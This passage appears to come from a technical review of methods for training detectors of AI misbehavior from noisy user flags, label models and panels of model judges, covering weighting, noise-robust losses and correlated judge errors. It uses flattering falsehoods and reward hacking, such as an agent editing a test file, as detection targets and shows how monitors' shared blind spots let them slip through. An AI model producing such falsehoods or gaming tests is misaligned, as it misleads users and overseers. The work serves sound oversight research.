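If a team knows the propensity of each flagged case, it can correct for the differences by weighting. A flagged case with propensity e stands for 1/e positive cases, of which 1/e − 1 are unlabeled among the presumed negatives. Bekker and colleagues therefore give the flagged case a weight of 1/e as a positive example and add a copy as a negative example with a weight of 1 − 1/e, which is below zero. They prove that the resulting average loss is unbiased. In the example, the two flagged falsehoods count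 as 25 cases each and the 38 flagged offenses as 1.32 each, for a total of 50 of each kind.

These weights are correct on average but very unstable. If users flag each of the 50 falsehoods with a probability of 4%, the weighted count has a standard deviation of about 35, and there is a 13% chance that users flag none of them, which makes the count zero. Errors in the propensity matter as much. A team that assumed 2% instead of 4% would count 100 falsehoods on average. *PUe* (2026) warns that the bias can become large when an incorrect estimate is close to zero. Estimates will be close to zero for any misbehavior that users rarely report.

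To estimate propensities from the flags themselves, a team has to assume that reporting depends on fewer features than misbehavior does. If users' willingness to report depends only on a reply's tone, for example, the team can sort replies by tone and apply the constant-propensity method within each group. Suppose the highest rate of confirmed flags among flattering replies is 4%. If some of those replies are certain to be false, 4% is the propensity, and the team can distinguish the falsehoods from honest flattery, which has no confirmed flags. But the team can't establish from the flags that any of the replies are certain to be false.

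Reporting may also depend on things the transcript doesn't record, such as what the user already knew. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) describes modeling as impossible then, unless the missing variables become available. Some methods avoid estimating propensities by making assumptions about how labeling works, for example that positive and negative cases never overlap. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* describes the existing assumptions as too strong and proposes a weaker one.

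Another option is to collect extra information about the flagged cases. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) uses a confidence score for each labeled case, an estimate of p(x). Dividing the estimated chance of a label by this score gives the propensity. The scores could come from several annotators or a language model, and they don't have to be accurate probabilities. If they put cases in the right order, the method still gives the best possible ranking, given enough data. It requires that there are no false flags and that every kind of misbehavior has some chance of being flagged. A model judge misled by flattering falsehoods would also give them low scores, and the method would then give them too little weight.

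### Conditions under which learning still works

Some patterns of error are harmless for certain purposes. Menon and colleagues first consider an error rate r(x) that varies with content but is the same for guilty and innocent cases. In that case

g(x) − ½ = (1 − 2r(x))·(p(x) − ½).

If r(x) is always below 50%, g(x) and p(x) are on the same side of 50%. A detector that is trained on the noisy labels and picks the more likely label for each case is therefore correct, even if nobody knows r(x).

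This result holds only for a cutoff of 50%. Suppose one kind of conversation has a 30% chance of misbehavior and is always labeled correctly, while another has a 10% chance and is labeled wrongly 40% of the time. Their chances of being flagged are 30% and 42%, so their order reverses even though both stay below 50%. The detector with the lowest balanced error can also change, which doesn't happen under random errors. Teams looking for rare misbehavior usually need a ranking or a low cutoff, so the result is of limited use to them. User flags also violate the result's premise, since users in the example miss 96% of flattering falsehoods.

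A 50% cutoff on the patterned flags still gives a usable detector, which catches all 50 noticeable offenses without a false alarm but misses all 50 falsehoods. The same cutoff caught nothing when the errors were random. A pattern in the errors can therefore make it easier to detect the misbehavior that users notice.

Menon and colleagues prove that noisy labels preserve the correct ranking of cases if errors concentrate on borderline ones. The proof requires both error rates to be highest where p(x), the probability of misbehavior, is near one half, and not to rise as p(x) moves toward 0 or 1. The two rates must also sum to less than 1, and the miss rate minus the false alarm rate must not increase as p(x) increases. Under these conditions, and with enough data, maximizing AUC on the noisy labels also maximizes the true AUC.

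Without the condition on the difference, a conversation more likely to contain misbehavior can be less likely to be flagged. Suppose users flag all misbehavior, but also flag 40% of innocent conversations where p(x) is 50% or less, and none where it is higher. A conversation with a 50% chance of misbehavior then has a 70% chance of being flagged, while one with a 55% chance of misbehavior has only a 55% chance of being flagged.

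Careful annotators plausibly make most of their errors near the boundary, where cases are hardest. In an experiment to distinguish handwritten sixes from sevens, Menon and colleagues flipped 45% of the training labels, mostly on digits close to the boundary. An algorithm designed for this kind of noise reached 81% accuracy on correct labels, compared with 69% for ordinary regression.

The patterned flags fail the test. Errors would peak at the boundary, as required, if correct refusals were treated as the innocent cases closest to it and flattering falsehoods as the guilty cases closest to it. But the miss rate minus the false alarm rate would then rise from below 0.37 at the refusals to above 0.92 at the falsehoods. Users in the example flag what annoys them, which has little to do with how hard a case is to judge.

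Bounded noise is a weaker assumption. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise*, require only that m(x) + f(x) be below 1 everywhere and that each rate have a maximum below 1. If a team knows the two maximums, it can label some cases with confidence:

- If g(x) is above (1 + f_max)/2, misbehavior is more likely than not.
- If g(x) is below (1 − m_max)/2, innocence is more likely than not.

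In the example, the largest false alarm rate is 32% and the largest miss rate is 96%, so the cutoffs are 66% and 2%. The method correctly labels the 50 noticeable offenses as misbehavior and the 9,400 other innocent conversations as innocent. It leaves the 500 refusals and 50 falsehoods undecided. Cheng, Liu and colleagues have people label a random sample of such undecided conversations, because a detector trained without them would have no examples of that kind. One in 11 of the undecided conversations contains misbehavior, compared with one in 163 of all unflagged conversations.

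This result depends on knowing the worst miss rate. A team that instead used the average miss rate, 60%, would set the lower cutoff at 20% and label every falsehood innocent. The result also depends on estimating flag rates precisely enough to separate 4% from a cutoff of 2%, and 50 conversations are too few to do that reliably.

### Sample sieves and second-order corrections

A sample sieve is meant to remove mislabeled examples during training without knowing the error rates. The version in *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses a loss equal to the cross entropy on the recorded label minus β times the average cross entropy on labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. The subtracted term rewards confident predictions. After each round of training, the sieve checks every example. With two classes, it drops those whose recorded label the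 model gives a probability below 50%, and the next round trains on the rest.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues prove that the sieve separates right labels from wrong ones perfectly, given a suitable β, unlimited data and a flexible enough network. The proof assumes that the content of a case fully determines its true label, and that every case is more likely to receive the correct label than any particular wrong one. The second assumption fails for flattering falsehoods, as it did in the version with random errors.

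In the patterned example, a fully flexible model with β between 0 and 1 leans toward "misbehavior" wherever the chance of a flag exceeds (1 − β)/2 + 0.024·β. This cutoff falls from 50% to 2.4% as β increases, but no cutoff can catch the falsehoods without also catching the refusals, because falsehoods are flagged 4% of the time and refusals 32%. With β at zero, the sieve drops all 198 false flags, but it also drops the two correct flags on falsehoods and keeps the 48 unflagged falsehoods as innocent examples. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable β may not exist when the noise is extreme.

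On images, where the assumptions are more realistic, the sieve works well. The table shows test accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with 60% of the training labels deliberately made wrong. The sieve in the last row also uses the images it dropped, without their labels.

| Training method | Random errors | Content-dependent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cross entropy | 74.1 | 44.6 |
| Generalized cross entropy | 82.5 | 32.9 |
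| L_DMI | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| Sieve | 89.8 | 85.5 |

Generalized cross entropy helps when label errors are random and does worse than plain cross entropy when they depend on content, but the size of that reversal is uncertain. *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2020) reports average accuracy over five runs of 59.8% for cross entropy and 60.8% for the generalized form when 60% of the labels had content-dependent errors.

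Zhu and colleagues' second-order approach addresses the problem that noisier kinds of cases have less influence on training. Under peer loss, which subtracts the penalty for a randomly mismatched input and label, a kind of case counts in proportion to 1 − m(x) − f(x). If there are no false flags on similar innocent conversations, this factor is 0.04 for flattering falsehoods and 0.76 for noticeable offenses, so a falsehood has about a nineteenth of the influence. Zhu and colleagues estimate how the error rates vary with the model's losses (their covariance) and subtract it. If the covariances are exact, the remaining problem is equivalent to one with random errors, which existing losses can handle. In their experiments, the corrected method reached 79.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 60% errors, compared with 77.7% for the sieve, and 74.2% on the Clothing1M photos, compared with 73.2%.

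The guarantees are weak for rare misbehavior. Zhu and colleagues' upper bound on the error rate of a detector trained with uncorrected peer loss includes twice the distance between the base rate and one half. At a base rate of 1%, that term alone is 0.98, so the bound is consistent with a detector that misclassifies 98% of conversations. Their guarantee for the corrected loss with imperfect covariances assumes that half of all cases are positive.

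Computing the covariances also requires an estimate of the true labels, which Zhu and colleagues get from a sample sieve. If β is zero, the sieve in the example would mark all 50 flattering falsehoods as innocent, and the correction would then treat them as innocent conversations with a false alarm rate of 4%.

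## Combining many weak signals into one label

The corrections for patterned errors had to estimate the true labels from the same flags they were meant to correct. A team with several sources of labels, such as user flags, a keyword rule and a model judge, can combine them with a label model. It estimates each source's error rates from how often the sources agree, then merges their votes into one probability for each conversation. This requires no checked labels, but most label models assume the sources make mistakes independently.

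### Estimating error rates from votes alone

Most label models descend from a method that the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. Suppose each source votes yes or no on every conversation, and let q be the current estimate of the chance that a conversation contains misbehavior. The method then works as follows:

1. Set q for each conversation to the share of sources that voted yes.
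2. Take the average q as the base rate. For each source, divide the sum of q over the conversations it voted yes on by the sum of q over all conversations. This gives the source's recall. The same calculation with 1 − q gives its false alarm rate.
3. Use these rates to recalculate q for each conversation with Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In step 3, the odds of misbehavior start at the base-rate odds. Each yes vote multiplies them by recall / false alarm rate, and each no vote multiplies them by (1 − recall) / (1 − false alarm rate). Multiplying is valid only if the sources' errors are independent given the true label. With more than two possible labels, each source has a confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each label to cases with each true label.

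The method needs at least three sources. Two sources produce four combinations of votes, which give only three independent frequencies, too few to determine a base rate and four error rates. Three sources give seven independent frequencies, as many as there are unknowns (a base rate and six error rates).

The table below adds two sources, a model judge and a keyword rule, to the flags from the original worked example. The judge catches 80% of misbehavior with a 5% false alarm rate, and the rule catches 50% with a 10% false alarm rate. Errors in all the sources are random and independent. The counts are rounded.

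| Sources voting yes | Conversations | With misbehavior | Chance of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 17 | 16 | 94% |
| Flag and judge | 25 | 16 | 64% |
| Judge and rule | 73 | 24 | 33% |
| Flag and rule | 23 | 4 | 18% |
| Judge only | 461 | 24 | 5% |
| Flag only | 173 | 4 | 2% |
| Rule only | 928 | 6 | 0.6% |
| None | 8,301 | 6 | 0.07% |

A majority vote labels all 137 conversations in the first four rows as misbehavior, and 60 of those labels are correct, a precision of 44%. A label model with the right error rates and a cutoff of 50% labels only the first two rows as misbehavior, with 32 correct labels and a precision of 76%. It misses more misbehavior than the majority vote, but a team can lower the cutoff or train the detector on the probabilities instead.

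Getting the right error rates is harder. The method's first pass estimates the base rate in this example at 6% instead of 1%, because it counts every lone vote as a third of a case. The true rates fit the votes exactly, so the method would stay at them if it reached them, but it can also stop at a worse solution. The four steps also don't refer to misbehavior; they look for whichever two-way split of the conversations best explains the votes. If the flags, the rule and the judge all react to angry users, that split may separate annoyed users from contented ones.

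### Rules that vote or abstain

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) adapted this approach to rules that a developer writes as short programs, called labeling functions. On each case, a labeling function votes +1, votes −1 or abstains. A rule for reward hacking might vote +1 if an agent edited the test file, −1 if the agent changed nothing outside the assigned function, and abstain otherwise. In the basic version, each rule has its own probability β of voting and probability α of being right when it votes. Training chooses the values of α and β that make the observed votes most probable.

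Combining the votes gives each case a probabilistic label. If the label gives a 70% chance of misbehavior, the final detector's loss on that case is 0.7·L₁ + 0.3·L₀, where L₁ is the penalty if the case is misbehavior and L₀ is the penalty if it isn't. Ratner and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, error falls with more unlabeled data at the same rate as it would with more hand-labeled data. One assumption is that once the votes are known, the case's other features carry no further information about the true label. This would be false if every rule abstained on flattering falsehoods but their text still distinguished them from honest praise.

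The basic version also assumes that half of all cases are positive, which causes errors when misbehavior is rare. In the worked example, 17% of flags are correct. If two independent sources with that accuracy flag the same conversation, the chance of misbehavior is 80%. A model that assumes balanced classes and gives each source an accuracy of 17% would count the second flag as further evidence of innocence and estimate the chance at 4%. Label models for rare misbehavior therefore need a realistic base rate as an input.

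Snorkel (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned data programming into a complete system. Users write the rules, a label model merges the rules' votes, and a neural network trains on the resulting probabilities. The network takes the case itself as input, so it can recognize examples that no rule covers. On a task about drugs that cause diseases, all 33 rules abstained on a sentence about magnesium and the muscle disease myasthenia gravis, but the trained network identified it correctly. Across the paper's tasks, models trained with Snorkel came within an average of 3.6% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labeled datasets.

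The label model itself contributed less, improving label accuracy over a majority vote by 0.1 to 7.0 percentage points in five applications. The Snorkel paper explains that weighting helps most when cases get a moderate number of votes. When few cases get more than one vote, there are few conflicts for weighting to resolve. When every case gets many votes from rules that are better than chance on average, a majority vote is already nearly always right.

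Majority vote did well in later comparisons. *WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) assembled 22 datasets with their rules and compared more than 120 combinations of methods. In its simulations with independent sources, label models differed most from one another when the sources varied widely in accuracy or seldom voted. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used majority vote by default because *WRENCH* had found it among the most consistent methods.

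That 2025 benchmark also tested the criticism that about 50 correct labels can replace a set of rules. On four of six older datasets, a model trained on fewer than 200 correct labels matched one that also trained on the rules' labels. On two harder tasks, with 31 and 77 classes, matching it took more than 1,000 correct labels. The task closest to misbehavior detection was finding unfair clauses in online terms of service, where over 90% of sentences belong to one class. On that task, the model trained only on correct labels stayed about 5 points behind, even with all the available correct labels.

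### What shared errors do to the estimates

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) replaces the repeated estimation with a formula, which makes the effect of shared errors easy to see. Suppose half of all cases contain misbehavior, and write each vote v and the true label Y as +1 for misbehavior and −1 for no misbehavior. A source's correlation with the truth, a, is then the average of v·Y. It is 1 for a source that is always right and 0 for one that guesses at random, and the source's accuracy is (1 + a)/2.

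Let r₁₂ be the average of v₁·v₂, which measures how far two sources agree. If their errors are independent, then

r₁₂ = a₁·a₂,

because Y² is always 1. The left side requires no true labels. A third source adds two more equations of this kind, and solving all three gives

a₁ = √(r₁₂·r₁₃ / r₂₃).

The formula gives only the size of a₁, so the sources also have to be better than chance on average. If most were worse, a solution with every label reversed would fit equally well.

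If three sources have correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, their pairwise agreements are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and the formula recovers √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8 for the first source. If the second and third sources shared some of their errors, their agreement could rise from 0.24 to 0.60.

| Source | True accuracy | True correlation | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
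|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Second | 80% | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Third | 70% | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The method now ranks the best source last, although none of the three has become less accurate. The second and third are wrong together on 15% of cases instead of 6%, and this extra agreement raises the method's estimates of their accuracy.

The merged labels get worse too. With these estimates, the second source outweighs the other two combined, so the label model always outputs that source's answer and is right 80% of the time. A majority vote would be right 83% of the time, and the first source alone 90%. In the fifth of cases where the first source disagrees with both others, the label model assigns 98% probability to the answer the other two share, which is correct only about a third of the time.

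A team with only these three sources would get no warning of shared errors, because the three estimates reproduce the three agreements exactly. A fourth source would reveal the problem, because r₁₂·r₃₄, r₁₃·r₂₄ and r₁₄·r₂₃ must all be equal if errors are independent. If the fourth source has a correlation of 0.5 with the true label and errs independently, the first two products are 0.096 and the third is 0.24. This mismatch could mean that the second and third sources share errors, or that the first and fourth do, and both explanations fit the votes. The first source is the best of the four under the first explanation, but under the second it ranks third and the second source is the best.

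Users who copy one another's flags can distort a label model's estimates of which sources are accurate. The Snorkel paper gives an extreme example with ten sources, which could equally be ten user accounts. Five are right 99% of the time and err independently, while the other five always vote alike and are right half the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the accuracy of the five identical sources at 100% and that of the five good ones at 50%. A coordinated group can therefore determine the labels without being a majority.

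### Model judges with shared blind spots

Model judges seem like natural independent sources for a label model, and combining them can improve results a lot. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system built from 33 judges and reward models, which are models trained to score answers. Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of math, science and knowledge questions, and Weaver picked one answer per question. Its picks were right 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 72.2% for choosing the most common answer and 69.1% for averaging the scores of ten leading reward models.

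Weaver assumes that verifiers make errors independently. It also uses correct labels on 1% of the data to estimate how often answers are right, and discards the least useful verifiers. The success rates of individual verifiers differed by up to 37.5 points, so weighting had large differences to correct. Gains shrank as the number of verifiers grew, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to biases that the verifiers share on hard questions. Picking one good answer out of 100 is also easier than labeling every case, because errors on the other 99 do no harm as long as a correct answer ranks first.

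Shared errors are common among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more of them among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. A standard formula translates the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ).

However many judges a team adds, this number can't exceed 1/ρ.

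*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often nine models from seven families made the same errors. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference label for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel.

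Some of the judges' shared "errors" may be defensible answers to ambiguous items, since Kohli deliberately sampled many items on which people disagreed. But the effective number of independent judges was also 2.0 on a test of picking the better of two chatbot responses. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

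Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that newer and more accurate judges share more of their errors. Ten judges made from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help, since frontier models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42 and Google's Gemini models had 0.40 among themselves. The shared errors in the triplet example correspond to a correlation of 0.49, so that example is realistic for current judges.

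The effective number measures how much evidence the votes contain, not how often their majority is right. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six frontier ones, which doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, while the three most accurate frontier models reached 93.3% on their own.

Shared errors matter most for a misbehavior detector when they fall on one kind of case. Suppose three judges each catch 90% of the noticeable offenses in the patterned example and 10% of the flattering falsehoods, so that each catches 50% of all misbehavior. If their errors were independent, all three would miss 12.5% of misbehavior. Instead they all miss 36.5%, and nearly all of it is flattering falsehoods. A label model that assumes independence would give those conversations a very low probability of misbehavior, and the final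 detector would learn from them not to flag flattering falsehoods.

### Modeling the dependence

If a team knows that two sources copy each other, it can treat them as one. Snorkel is designed to find such pairs from the votes. This works well for near-duplicate rules, which agree far more often than their accuracy could explain. In a test that pooled 125 rules from many users for finding married couples in news text, modeling the strongest correlations raised F1 to 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best single user's rules.

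Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for every pair of judges. With votes J of 0 or 1, the log-odds of a positive label become

b₀ + Σ aⱼ·Jⱼ + Σ bⱼₖ·Jⱼ·Jₖ.

If two judges tend to raise the same false alarms, their pair term b is negative, and two yes votes count for less than the sum of their separate weights. Pair terms can also capture information that no single judge's vote contains. In one of the paper's theoretical examples, every judge votes yes half the time whatever the true label is, but the judges mostly vote alike on positive cases and independently on negative ones. A weighted vote cannot use this difference, but a rule based on how lopsided the vote is becomes almost perfect as judges are added.

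With six judges, the pairwise model was right on 90% of cases in a relevance task, compared with 80% for majority vote. It scored 79% against 69% in a toxicity task, and 68% against 60% in a test of summaries. The model was fitted on 1,000 to 3,000 unlabeled cases, and the toxicity task deliberately included as many highly toxic comments as harmless ones. If 1% of cases were misbehavior, the same number of cases would contain only 10 to 30 examples from which to estimate how judges label it.

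*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for hidden factors that influence many judges at once. One factor represents the quality being judged, and the others represent shared biases, such as a preference for long answers. CARE has two versions, which make different statistical assumptions about the scores. The table gives accuracy in percent for panels of 11 to 20 small models on tasks with human labels.

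| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 69.1 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| Preferred chatbot answer | 51.7 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| Better of two answers (PKU) | 70.1 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Safer of two answers (PKU) | 69.8 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Preferred forum reply | 62.6 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Better summary | 60.0 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

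Dawid and Skene's method scores 4 points higher than majority vote on toxic comments but 15 points lower on both PKU tasks. CARE-Tensor beats majority vote on all six tasks, but CARE-SVD scores 8 points lower than majority vote on forum replies. A team without checked labels couldn't tell which of these results to expect on its own data.

CARE also needs a way to identify which hidden factor represents quality. By default, it picks the factor behind the strongest variation that the judges share, assuming that biases are weaker or affect fewer judges. If confident flattery inflates every judge's ratings, the strongest factor could be flattery. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when the default is doubtful. *JABER* (2026) uses a related model to check existing labels. It jointly estimates whether a label is correct and whether the judges share a persistent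 bias.

Hossain and colleagues are more cautious about such methods. They tested two rules for keeping only the most trustworthy majority decisions. One discounts agreement between judges whose errors correlate, and the other counts only support from outside a group of judges with a known weakness. In constructed cases where that group failed together, the second rule raised precision by 2 to 5 points over requiring a 75% majority, while the first lowered it by 3 points at the highest error rate. As the majority became less reliable in these cases, the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent. On eight sets of factual claims, neither rule beat a plain majority.

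### Rating individual reviewers and flaggers

Estimating reliability person by person works best for people who label many cases. *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes CLARA, a system Facebook deployed to combine its content reviewers' decisions. Like Dawid and Skene's method, CLARA estimates a confusion matrix for each reviewer, a true label for each item and the overall rate of each label. It also accepts scores from machine learning models, treating them as if they came from additional reviewers.

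CLARA requests another review only when its certainty about an item is too low. Suppose flagged conversations have a 17% chance of misbehavior, and reviewers miss 20% of misbehavior and wrongly label 10% of innocent conversations as misbehavior. One "innocent" verdict lowers the chance to 4%, so a team that wants 90% certainty can stop there. After one "misbehavior" verdict, the chance is only 62%, so the team needs another review. A second "misbehavior" verdict would raise it to 93%. In production, CLARA needed up to 20% fewer reviews than majority vote. Nguyen and colleagues note that reviewers' mistakes often correlate with an item's difficulty, which the deployed version didn't model. On hard items, a second agreeing verdict is therefore weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

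Ordinary users leave a much shorter record. One way to rate them is to start everyone at the average accuracy and adjust each rating as reviewers check that user's flags. If the starting point counts as one correct flag out of six, a user whose only checked flag was correct moves from 17% to 29%, and a user with 15 correct flags out of 20 moves to 62%. Tschiatschek and colleagues proposed a more elaborate method of this kind in 2018 for finding fake news on social networks. It estimates each user's flagging accuracy from expert verdicts and chooses which stories to send to the experts partly to learn more about the users.

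Rating each account's reliability can turn hostile flags into evidence. If an account flags 5% of innocent conversations and only 1% of those with misbehavior, each of its flags should divide the odds of misbehavior by five. The ratings need expert verdicts, because a label model that uses only votes can rate a large hostile group as the reliable one. They also need accounts to behave consistently. An attacker can earn a high rating by flagging obvious offenses, then use it to give false flags against an innocent target more weight.

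A single rating per user also hides how the user's accuracy varies with the kind of conversation. In the patterned example, every user could have the same 17% precision, even though their flags on noticeable offenses are always right and their flags on correct refusals are always wrong. Separate ratings for each kind of conversation would fix that, if reviewers checked enough flags of each kind. But the two flags on flattering falsehoods are too few for a rating, and the 48 falsehoods that nobody flagged don't count toward any user's rating.

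## Experiments that add known errors to a detector's labels

Researchers can measure how much wrong labels harm a detector by adding the errors themselves. They start with checked labels, change some of those in the training set by a known rule, and test the resulting detector on checked labels they did not change. They also train a second detector on the original training labels as a control. The difference between the two detectors' test scores measures the harm from that kind of error at that rate.

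The researcher chooses the rule for adding errors, so real flags may contain other kinds of error. The design also assumes that the checked labels are correct and that they name the right behavior. The same noise rate also makes positive labels less reliable when misbehavior is rare. Suppose a researcher flips 15% of labels at random. Three quarters of the positive labels are correct if 35% of cases are truly positive, but only about 5% are correct if the base rate is 1%.

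### Hallucination labels with 15% errors

The experiment closest to misbehavior detection concerns hallucination. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers that three language models gave to questions about a supplied document. An answer counts as a hallucination if any sentence in it contradicts the document or makes a claim the document doesn't mention. By that definition, 35% are hallucinations.

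Eighteen annotators labeled the answers sentence by sentence, with up to six votes on each. They found the task hard, partly because some of the documents are very long. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time, so the checked labels also contain some errors.

Chen and colleagues made four corrupted versions of the labels:

- **Random flips** reverse 15% of the labels.
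- **Dissenting worker** picks annotators at random and uses their votes wherever they differed from the final label, until 15% of labels are wrong. This imitates reviewers with poor training.
- **Dissenting label** replaces final labels with minority votes from any annotator, again up to 15%. This imitates poor quality control.
- **Model judge** uses the verdicts of a commercial language model, which are right 74.9% of the time.

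They then fine-tuned (further trained) Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, on each version. The table gives the scores on checked test labels.

| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| Model judge | 0.643 | 70.1% |
| Dissenting worker | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Dissenting label | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 73.2% |

All four kinds of error lowered F1, by 0.020 to 0.032. A detector that raised an alarm on every answer would score about 0.52, and the errors removed between a seventh and a fifth of the trained detector's lead over that baseline.

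Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that content-dependent errors, as opposed to random ones, significantly hinder detection. Their training results don't support this, and they report no significant difference between the two when they discuss those results. Random flips produced the lowest F1 but also the highest accuracy, slightly above that of the detector trained on checked labels. Each condition has a single score without error bars, and with 645 test answers, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. An experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate difference between kinds of error.

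It may also understate the damage from all of them, because Chen and colleagues chose each detector's cutoff to maximize F1 on the checked test labels. Random errors do much of their harm by shifting the best cutoff, and this procedure undoes the shift. A team with only flags couldn't use it, because it would have no checked labels.

The two dissent schemes also produce a mild form of systematic noise. They change labels only where annotators disagreed, which tends to happen on borderline cases, and Menon and colleagues proved that errors concentrated on such cases can leave the ranking intact. The schemes also can't reproduce a mistake that all annotators make, because the checked label already contains it. The flattering falsehoods in the patterned example lead to this kind of mistake, since nearly all users miss them.

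The model judge's errors could include such blind spots. A detector trained on the judge's verdicts reached an F1 of 0.643, while the judge scored 0.694, so a team able to run the judge on every answer would have done better to use it directly. Even the detector trained on checked labels scored lower than the judge, though Chen and colleagues had to leave out the longest 16% of its training examples. Adding three labeled examples to the judge's prompt barely changed its score, whether the labels were checked (0.692) or corrupted (0.685 to 0.692).

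### Random and patterned errors in text classifiers

The expectation that patterned errors do more harm than random ones owes much to *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* by Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), who fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to sort news by topic. On 108,000 English stories, making 70% of the labels wrong at random lowered accuracy only from 94.4% to 85.5%. On headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá, two African languages, they used labels from keyword rules, such as a list of African countries and capitals for the topic "Africa". Half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and accuracy fell from 83.6% to 47.0%. A third of the Yorùbá labels were wrong, and accuracy fell from 74.5% to 64.7%.

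The training losses suggest a reason. On the English stories, BERT learned the correct labels first, so the wrong ones still had high losses when training stopped. Ranking examples by loss picked out the wrong labels with an AUC above 0.90, even when 70% of the labels were wrong. With the keyword rules, the AUC was much lower, because BERT learned right and wrong labels at similar rates. Methods designed for noisy labels have guarantees mainly for random errors. They improved on plain training by less than 4 points with random errors and less than 1.5 points with the rules.

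However, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues never tested both kinds of error on the same data. With 70% of its labels wrong, the English set still had about 32,000 correct ones, while the Hausa set had about 1,000. Some of the collapse in Hausa may be due to the small dataset, the short headlines or BERT modeling Hausa less well than English. A follow-up, *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023), took BERT's robustness to random errors as established and did not test it.

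Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random and plausible label errors more directly. They trained Laya, a classifier with 395 million parameters, on 2,818 short messages that a language model had written and labeled, and tested it on 1,065 others. They changed 20% of the training labels to a random wrong option in one version, and to the wrong option that a well-trained model ranked highest in another, so that questions about logging in were labeled as questions about passwords. Accuracy was 86.9% with the original labels, 83.5% with random errors and 79.4% with plausible ones. They estimated that training on the full set with random errors was as effective as training on about 1,100 correctly labeled messages, and that with plausible errors it was as effective as training on 455.

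They also had a second language model label the test messages, to find out which kind of error is more realistic. On questions with several options, it disagreed with the original label 33 times. It chose the plausible wrong option in 11 to 18 of those cases, depending on how they had identified that option, compared with about 9 expected by chance.

These results rest on one training run for each kind of error. Khan and Misri also used the test messages to decide which wrong options were plausible, which may exaggerate the difference. Both kinds of error count as random under Song and colleagues' definition, because the chance of each depends only on the true label. A detector that answers yes or no has only one wrong label for each case, so this difference can't arise, and what matters is which cases get the wrong label.

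### Why the results disagree

These experiments use "content-dependent" or "realistic" for different kinds of error. A keyword rule mislabels every headline that contains a misleading word, and a network can learn that pattern from the text. Dissenting annotators mislabel scattered hard cases that have less in common. As this difference would suggest, the keyword rule's errors did great damage in Hausa, while the annotators' errors did no more damage than random flips in TRIVIA+. Errors in user flags are probably more like the keyword rule's, to the extent that users resent the same kinds of reply and enjoy the same kinds of flattery.

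Random errors can also seem nearly harmless or very damaging depending on when training stops. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues stopped when accuracy on held-back noisy labels was highest. When they instead trained until the loss stopped falling, accuracy was 43.8% instead of 85.5% on the English stories with 70% random errors, and 65.1% instead of 85.9% on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped.

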